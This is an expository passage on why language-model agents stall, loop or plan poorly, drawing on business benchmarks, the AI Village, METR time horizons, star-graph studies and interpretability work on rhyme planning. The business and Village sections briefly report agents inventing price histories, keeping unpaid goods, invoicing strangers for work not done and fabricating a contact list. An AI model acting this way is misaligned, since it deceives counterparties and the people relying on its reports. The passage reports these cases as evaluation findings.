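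The timing also leaves open the possibility that forgetting causes the failures. Once the history is full, every new message pushes out an old one, and an agent could fail weeks later because it has lost a supplier's address or an early decision. A separate experiment offers some evidence against this. GPT-4o mini did worse with a history of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, but if it mainly suffered from forgetting, we would expect the longer history to help. The old material still in view may have distracted or misled it.

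### Later scores and real businesses

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version from the company that ran the first test. The simulation lasts a full year, suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The company also added better tools for notes and reminders and made the scoring rule clearer. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models in late September. These are average bank balances after a year that began with $500:

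| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

The best models used their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the original test slowed down. This is a large improvement in persistence, though the new reminders and clearer instructions may account for some of it. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the leading models can evidently keep a business running for thousands of steps.

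Models don't yet run the vending business especially well. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made, though nobody has measured a person doing this. Models can also raise their scores by behaving in ways a real owner would not want. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it bargained with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

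Agents have done worse at running real businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents in real shops had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and judgment. They also tended to put pleasing customers ahead of making money, which may come from training that rewards pleasing replies.

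Some agents given almost complete freedom have simply waited. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they earned nothing. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Others were active but did useless or harmful things, such as Qwen 3.8, which invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done.

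Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, used the newest public models. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The models had bank accounts, payment processing, web hosting and email, but could not contact strangers to make sales.

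| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |

All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent the least, with about $65 per business going to advertising. It also refused to accept some websites' terms of service. Ranking agents by profit over a short period can favour one that does little, much as counting turns favoured the most cautious film narrator.

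The losses are weak evidence about whether the models can plan, because three days is too short to judge a new business and Andon Labs did not compare the agents with human founders working under the same rules. The agents invented a product, built a website and opened for business without anyone choosing the steps for them, which is better evidence of their ability to plan.

### Agents with a computer and an open goal

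The AI Village is a long-running public experiment in which several models each have their own computer and internet access, and share a group chat. The organisers set a new goal every few weeks. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 16 goals and 19 models from April to December 2025.

Early agents often stopped working on the goal. OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its assigned task and worked on spreadsheets instead, and GPT-5 did this for weeks at a time. Counting actions would not detect this kind of stalling, because an agent filling in a spreadsheet is still acting. When the task was to organise an event, o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours.

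Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up instead. For two weeks it acted as though its computer had trapped it, and it published a plea for help, but it was actually clicking in the wrong place. Tekofsky suspects that its notes made the problem worse, because it had recorded earlier misclicks as system bugs and came to expect more of them. It might not have given up if it could have listed its product through a text command.

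Agents released late in 2025 did better. GPT-5.2 showed neither the spreadsheet habit nor the invented resources, and Gemini 3 Pro continued through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completing 15 chess matches and 18 museum exhibits, while the older model completed 8 of each. The late agents still often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks and an open-ended goal began to require new ideas.

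The Village also provided a small example of agents settling too early. In a contest to play as many games as possible, the agents used a shared chat to tell each other which games were going well, and they copied the good choices. When the organisers repeated the contest without the chat, each agent stayed with the first game it had tried, much like the greedy models in bandit tests.

Tekofsky warns that the Village shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often. Each model runs as a single copy with one set of memories, so one bad note might shape its behaviour for months, and a fresh copy might behave differently. The agents also mislead each other. In a few trials, an agent working alone was about as effective as the whole group. Because all the agents use the same general scaffold, one that fails at email in a browser might succeed if it could send messages directly.

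The charity fundraiser shows that a final result can be a misleading measure of agents' abilities. Agents raised about $2,000 in 2025. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that newer models raised $510 when they tried again in 2026. The newer agents did more impressive work, producing websites, a promotional video and a quiz. But people had given most of the donations in 2025 because they enjoyed following the project, and they could also join the chat and prompt the agents. In 2026 the chat was closed to people, and the novelty had worn off.

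The agents contributed to the poor result too. They did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents, where few readers had money to give. GPT-5.4 no longer looped or went idle as older OpenAI models had, but it did a new kind of busywork, searching the Village's history over and over. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model that joined in the last days, spent part of its time waiting. The lower total could reflect worse judgment, less human help, a smaller audience, or all three, and one fundraiser a year is too little evidence to separate these causes.

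### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure progress on long tasks more systematically. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes clear that this length is the time a skilled person would take, not the time the agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

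METR pays software, machine-learning and security professionals to do the tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For a model with a horizon of four hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

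A model's failures depend a great deal on the particular task, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every attempt has an even chance. GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few long tasks that Opus 4.6 could not do. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

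The human times are also uncertain. Of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by more than a factor of two in either direction.

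*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending the tasks a system can handle from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

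The kind of task matters more to the question of stalling than these statistical problems do. In METR's typical long task, an agent repeatedly fixes a complex system, and each repair reveals a new fault. An agent that looped or lost track of what it had tried would fail, so success on tasks that take a person many hours is good evidence that current models can keep making progress. But most of these tasks state exactly what counts as success, and a program can check it, so they don't show what an agent does when it has to decide for itself what is worth doing.

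### Research and judgment

In November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported on how well public models can do work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. When models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful.

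The training explanation fits this pattern. Developers can automatically reward a model for a working program or a correct proof, but not as easily for a good choice of research question, whose value may not be clear for months. The pattern doesn't rule out a deeper limit on judgment, since nobody has trained models on such choices as extensively as on code.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

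Models that only stalled and looped could hardly have contributed that much. However, the estimate covers a whole company, where people and AI systems work together, and it doesn't measure how often a researcher chose the next experiment or stepped in when an agent went wrong. Both METR results could be true if people supplied much of the judgment and models did much of the work that followed. Readers can't confirm this from the published assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

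## Why a next-word predictor may stall or loop

Experiments on small networks suggest that training a model to predict the next token can leave it unable to make the one choice that matters. A model in that position may repeat itself instead. This problem is narrower than the one some critics describe. They attribute all these failures to generating text one token at a time, which they say makes planning impossible.

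### The argument from architecture

In *Can an A.I. Make Plans?*, a New Yorker article from March 2024, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that language models can't simulate the future, and that making them larger or training them differently couldn't fix this. He cited tests in which Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. Changing the 4 to a 6 works, but GPT-4 got it wrong. They also asked for a poem whose last line reversed the words of its first. A person would think about the last line before writing the first, but GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which left it with a last line that made no sense.

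Newport's explanation is that the networks are feedforward. To score the next token, the network passes information once, in one direction, through a fixed series of layers. On his blog, he called the design "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration".

That is true of a single token, but a reader of the blog replied that the software adds each token to the input for the next one, which creates a loop. A model that writes out its working can try 7 × 5 in the equation, get 99, note that the total is too low and try 7 × 6. The network hasn't changed, but its input now includes the failed attempt and its result. The model can't delete that attempt, but it can write that the step was wrong and continue from an earlier one. Antikythera's *Generality* similarly argues that a network that answers by reflex when rushed can write plans and counterfactuals when it has time.

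Newport (2026) kept to a version of his view in *AI Reality Check*, saying that a model asked for a plan writes "a story of a plan" and never checks the steps against the goal. He considers coding agents an exception, because ordinary software can run their code and send back the errors. His claim about plans doesn't fit the formal planning tests, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for 231 obfuscated problems without tools or feedback. A story that only sounded like a plan would rarely meet every precondition over hundreds of steps.

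According to research reviewed in *Know When to Stop* (2026), reasoning models spend much of their text confirming earlier steps and rarely catch errors that way. Reconsidering can also introduce errors. In more than 67% of the cases where longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model explicitly reconsidered and then abandoned its approach.

*When extended reasoning fails* reports that accuracy on puzzles that need exact tracking fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. It attributes this drop to a hard limit in the architecture. But GPT-5 produced a 1,729-step lift plan, so a limit near 50 steps can't apply to every task and model of this design.

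### How training can miss the decisive step

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) examines how models learn rather than how they generate text. Critics often point out that small errors add up over a long text. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a model with this problem may still have learned a good plan, which software could recover by checking for errors and backtracking. That remedy fails if the model never learned the right step.

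They designed a simple problem in which this happens. A star graph has several separate paths leading out from a central point, and every point, or node, has a number. The model receives a list of the connections in random order, the number of the centre, and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. In this invented example, two paths leave node 7:

7 → 3 → 9 → 4

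7 → 5 → 2 → 8

If the goal is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. It is easy to find by working backwards, because only 2 leads to 8 and only 5 leads to 2.

During training, the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier tokens in view, a method called teacher forcing.

| Correct answer so far | Token to predict | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Work out which path ends at 8 |
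| 7, 5 | 2 | Find the connection that starts at 5 |
| 7, 5, 2 | 8 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

The model can make the last two predictions with only a lookup, without using the goal. It learns this shortcut early and gets those tokens right from then on, so training on them does not help it learn to work backwards.

Only the choice after 7 can still teach the model the backward search, and the feedback from it is all-or-nothing. A method that gets a single link wrong ends up at an arbitrary node, so it does no better than guessing. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proved that once a model has perfected the shortcut, learning the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, which means deciding whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Parity is known to be hard for the usual training methods, because a rule that overlooks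 even one digit is right only half the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 graphs until the networks reproduced the training answers perfectly, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With d paths to choose from, the networks found the right one about 1/d of the time, the same as guessing. When given a random first step, they almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, which is not a Transformer like most language models, failed in the same way. This suggests that the failure comes from the training method rather than from one type of network.

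### Changes that remove the failure

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the path backwards from the goal, which makes every step a lookup. With this change, even small networks trained from scratch solved the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but the task was usually too hard to learn.

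Another remedy is to make the model predict further ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks to predict one extra token at each step. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. In a simplified network, they found that the first layer learned to attend to the goal and the second to find the node before it, so the network worked backwards from the goal. The network makes the extra prediction only in training and afterwards writes one token at a time.

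Hu and colleagues found that predicting the whole path at once failed on larger graphs, those with five paths or with two paths of 20 nodes. They solved both by training a network to predict the token that follows the opening part of a text and the token that precedes the closing part. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports tests in which this method failed on some graphs, whereas training a network to predict its own next internal state worked on every graph tested.

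These results count against Newport's claim that different training can't help, at least for this problem. But star graphs are designed to contain a shortcut, and ordinary tasks may not. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues used graphs that branch at every node, that shortcut no longer worked, and models began to learn the task with ordinary next-token training.

The benefit of predicting further ahead also varies. Accuracy rose from 10% to 87% on a logic problem that requires choosing true or false for many variables at once, but only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), the best version raised accuracy on Blocksworld from 78% to 86% with the largest training set.

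Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that a similar shortcut harms fiction. Suppose a novel opens with a conflict, then gives a backstory that later resolves it. The novelist has to plan the backstory before writing the conflict, but a model in training sees both the conflict and the backstory before it predicts the resolution. It might learn to write resolutions without learning to prepare for them, which would lead to arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings.

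Even if this explanation is right, it would not explain stalling. A network that fails on a star graph picks a path at random and follows it to the end, so it commits to a wrong path instead of stalling. To stall, the network must also have an easy way to go back.

### When the easy action leads backwards

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) consider a student model that learns from a teacher model's written reasoning. At a difficult point, the teacher usually takes a step forward, but sometimes it restates a fact or starts again.

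Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct step forward. The teacher takes that step with probability 1 − p and an easy action, the same in every situation, with probability p. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these q₀ for the easy action and q₁, …, qₙ for the n hard ones. Training minimises the average error:

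L = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ ln qᵢ, where q₀ + Σ qᵢ = 1

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't reduce the error. This means that the weight of each action in the formula, divided by its probability, must give the same number μ:

p/q₀ = μ and (1 − p)/(n qᵢ) = μ

So q₀ = p/μ and qᵢ = (1 − p)/(nμ). Added together, all the probabilities come to 1/μ, and since they must add up to 1, μ = 1. The result is Proposition 3.1 in the paper:

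q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

The student learns how often each action occurs overall. The easy action has probability p, while the n hard actions split the remaining 1 − p equally. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy action whenever p > (1 − p)/n, or n > (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3, this happens when there are three or more hard actions.

| Hard actions the student can't tell apart (n) | Probability of each | Probability of the easy action | Greedy choice |
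|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The hard action |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A hard action, possibly the wrong one |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | The easy action |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | The easy action |

With three or more, the student takes the easy action every time, although the teacher did so only 30% of the time. If that action leads back to the same situation, the student stalls. This effect comes from averaging and doesn't require any attitude to risk, although Pipis and colleagues call it risk aversion.

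They tested it with a Transformer of about 85 million parameters on star graphs with five paths. In the training examples, a walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. With greedy decoding, the trained network often shuttled between the start and the centre. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. On graphs with shorter paths, where the first choice is easier to learn, the same network did not loop. Much smaller networks looped even on these graphs, so a lack of capacity can also make a step hard to learn.

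### Repeated errors and growing confidence

A model can also loop when no choice is especially hard. In another experiment, the walker picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A network that had learned this behaviour perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 every time. The trained network's probabilities were slightly off, and they tended to be off in the same direction on each return to the start. With greedy decoding, it kept choosing the same paths, visiting the most common one about 12 times on average, and it reached the goal in only 44% of cases.

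Copying its own earlier choice can't fully explain why the network's second-ranked path, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same between 60% of consecutive visits.

Once a loop has started, repetition can strengthen it. Pipis and colleagues added endlessly looping examples, at a share of 0.1%, to the training data for the 0.7/0.3 walker. The network's probability of returning to the start then climbed towards 1 the longer it looped, which did not happen without those examples. Ordinary training text also includes heavily repeated passages, which might teach a language model that repetition usually continues. The self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found may be related.

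Pipis and colleagues later corrected a programming error in these small-network experiments and reran them. Some details changed, but the main conclusions did not.

### Loops in real reasoning models

Researchers have long known that greedy decoding causes repetition, and they described it in language models as early as 2018. The problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suggest that it returned because written reasoning contains so much restating and starting again.

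They measured it on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, with 20 attempts per problem. An answer counted as looping if the same run of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. These are the rates with greedy decoding:

| Model | Answers that looped (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37 |
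| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10 |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of both OpenThinker3 models) | 4 |

A student model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between 30% and 4% suggests that the smaller OpenThinker3 model learned imperfectly. It also looped on 51% of its attempts at harder problems and 13% at easier ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception. They looped more on easy problems, often because they had found the answer and then kept writing that they would present it. This is more like two chatbots repeatedly saying goodbye to each other than like a model getting stuck on a hard step.

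In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to pair up 12 letters and calculate a probability, but it kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the text just before the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue it 50 times, with some randomness. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations as reaching a useful insight, but only one of the student's. This is consistent with the student giving too little probability to the step that would move the solution forward, though the example covers only one problem.

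In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between looping and either size or teaching on 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division. Size seems to help in some model families and not in others. The three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all looped on 27% to 31% of the tasks, while the rate among the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on about 5% of the tasks when reasoning and never on a set of contest problems.

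### What randomness can and can't fix

Most chat products set a temperature, a number that controls the randomness in choosing each token. The software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and one close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding.

If the model gives three hard actions a probability of 0.23 each and an easy one 0.30, it takes the easy action every time at temperature 0, about 54% of the time at 0.2, and 30% of the time at 1. So randomness can get it out of a loop. But even at temperature 1, it takes the correct step only 23% of the time, compared with 70% for its teacher. If every other action led back to the same choice, the model would need 4.3 attempts on average to take the correct step, while the teacher would need 1.4.

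The star-graph experiments showed the same pattern. When the training examples also included some wrong turns, the network at temperature 1 reached the goal 72% of the time, but its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's. Randomness worked much better in the experiment where the network only slightly favoured some paths, raising accuracy to about 99% with walks no longer than the teacher's.

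Developers of reasoning models usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 73% of problems correctly at temperature 0.6 and 62% with greedy decoding, because greedy answers often looped or ran out of space. Too much randomness causes other errors, such as steps along connections that don't exist. Duan and colleagues found that loops of repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1.

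Software can instead lower the score of any token that has already appeared. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) found this unreliable, because it can spoil text where repetition is appropriate. Changing the training examples may address the cause more directly. When Pipis and colleagues trained a network on paths from a walker that favoured routes it had not yet tried, the network learned to do the same and stopped looping, even with greedy decoding.

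### From puzzles to stories and agents

Applying Pipis and colleagues' account to stalled stories or agents is inference, because they studied neither. In the heist, the hard actions would be the four routes into the museum, and the easy action would be comparing them again. If the model split a probability of 0.7 evenly among the routes, each would get 0.175, and greedy decoding would choose another comparison, at 0.3.

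This comparison has two problems. First, the heist has no single correct route, so even a perfect student would divide its probability among the four, and more training on similar stories would not change that. Second, a model chooses one token at a time. All four routes could begin with the words "They go in through", and that opening would then have their combined probability of 0.7, making it more likely than stalling. The model would stall for this reason only if the different ways forward began with different words.

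Ordinary chat products also use randomness. If each reply had an independent 30% chance of stalling, six stalled replies in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times. For a long stall to be likely, the chance must therefore be higher from the start or grow during the conversation. It could grow because every stalled reply stays in the transcript, which would fit Sukino's advice to delete repeated passages instead of telling the model to stop. The chance could be high from the start if post-training rewarded lists of options and questions, much as chatbot training seems to have given Llama 3.1 its bias towards inaction.

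These causes lead to different predictions. If the model stalls because choices are hard to learn, it should stall more on difficult choices than on trivial ones, and larger models in a family should usually stall less. If stalling is a habit from post-training, the model may stall even on trivial choices, such as the colour of napkins. If the transcript is prolonging the stall, restarting from a short neutral summary should end it.

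Agents can easily return to where they were in many ways, such as by rereading a file or by undoing a move, as models did in the 8-puzzle. In Pokémon, Claude circled the same buildings, which looks like the repeated errors in the star-graph experiments. But agents also loop because they have written down a wrong fact or can't see a switch, and better next-word probabilities would not correct either problem.

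An agent has an advantage over a model reasoning alone because the results of its actions add new information to the text. That may not be enough if the text already contains a long record of confusion. On another contest problem, QwQ-32B corrected its student's mistake every time it took over early, but when it took over after the student had looped several times, it fell into the same loop in all five greedy continuations.

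## Signs of planning inside the network

Readers can rarely tell from a finished text whether the model looked ahead. A model could have chosen a good rhyme before starting the line or only on reaching the last word. Training can fail to produce foresight, as it did in the networks that guess at star graphs, but larger language models may have some. To find out, researchers study activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes each token.

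### Reading a plan and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the activations, such as a word the model will write later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough to show planning. A model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 isn't planning, yet a probe could predict many of its later numbers. Probes also detect information the model never uses.

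Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or idea that causes it to write that word or idea, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably write "is" either way, so it would meet only the first condition.

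To test these conditions, researchers have to change the activations. They can suppress a representation, strengthen it or swap in one from another text, then let the model continue and see which words change.

### How Claude reached a rhyme

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the first line of a couplet: "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, using sound and meaning to arrive at "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

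The researchers traced the calculation with a second network that approximates Claude but is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as particular words or sounds. Features for rhyming sounds were active on the word "it". At the line break, they activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", before Claude had written any of the second line.

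The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also added a feature for "green", Claude was likely to end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same change had no effect at any token other than the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude used a transition that suited "habit" instead. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

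Lindsey and colleagues repeated the test on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. One of the successes they list ends with "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

The 70% measures how often Claude wrote towards a target that the researchers supplied, not how often it chooses one itself. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Claude may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan. Across their work on the model, the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it worked. Even so, one well-tested case is enough to refute the claim that a model trained to predict the next token can never choose a later word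 and write towards it.

### Smaller models and other families

A model can also produce a good rhyme without planning it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model appears to have improvised the rhyme.

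When the same model wrote code, it planned at some points and improvised at others. In one task, it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. As it wrote the variable name "digits", a feature for "sort" was already active, and the model went on to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began a different program, which never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

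Hanna and Ameisen studied how model size affects planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models continued sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

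Suppressing the features for the coming noun made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. Multiplying those features by five made the models, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters, much better at choosing the article in cases they had got wrong. These mid-sized models therefore had a mechanism for anticipating the noun, but it was often too weak to change the article.

Couplets were harder. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymed about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the rewritten line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The model seemed to start the second line with little planning, detect when the line was about to end, and then retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. Sometimes it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

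Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the difference between a model's activations on lines with two different rhyme sounds:

s = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the original sound)

They added s to the activations at one token at the end of the first line. Most of the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was about to end a line with "every trick", but the change made "sun and rain" the more likely ending.

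In a test for backward planning, each model had to fill in the missing last word of the second line without seeing the first. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been chosen to lead up to that rhyme.

Maar and colleagues compared each result with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether a rewritten line suited the new rhyme better than the original line did. A model could beat chance by setting up only a short phrase near the end of a line. Lines that rhyme with "light" may also share subjects, such as night and the moon, so adding s could change the line's subject as well as its ending.

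Changing the activations at the line break gives better evidence of a plan than changing them on the last word of the first line, because the model has already processed that word by then. Changing them on the word is a little like changing the word itself. A model that looks back only when producing the rhyme would then use a different sound, without having planned anything.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the line break and the last word in three model families. When the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, from only five pairs of prompts). Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched unless the researchers replaced the activations at the last word instead.

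A probe could nevertheless read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three models, though Qwen and Llama didn't rely on that information at that point. Ma and Rui found that this readable information increased with model size within each family. But size can't be the only reason a model uses it, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

Post-training seems to help models plan. Maar and colleagues generally found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the versions trained only on text prediction. Nainani and colleagues found that the text-prediction version of Gemma-2-2B already planned in some coding tasks, but less effectively than the post-trained version, so post-training apparently improved an existing ability in that model.

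### How far ahead the information reaches

Ma and Rui also used probes on ordinary text. The probes became less accurate the further ahead the word was, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes predicted it far more accurately. How far ahead probes can predict a word therefore depends on what the model is writing.

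Studies of written reasoning give a similar result. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that, over the next eight tokens, the network held less information about tokens further ahead, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge. The information extended further on tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares text generated from a formal grammar with path-finding problems. Activations before the answer had little in common with later ones in the grammar task, but they remained related in path-finding, where the first step depends on the destination.

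These measurements show what information researchers can read out of a model, but the model may not use that information. To demonstrate the difference, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Earlier researchers had treated successful probes on similar tasks as evidence of planning. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear.

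Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal were not very specific to it either. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

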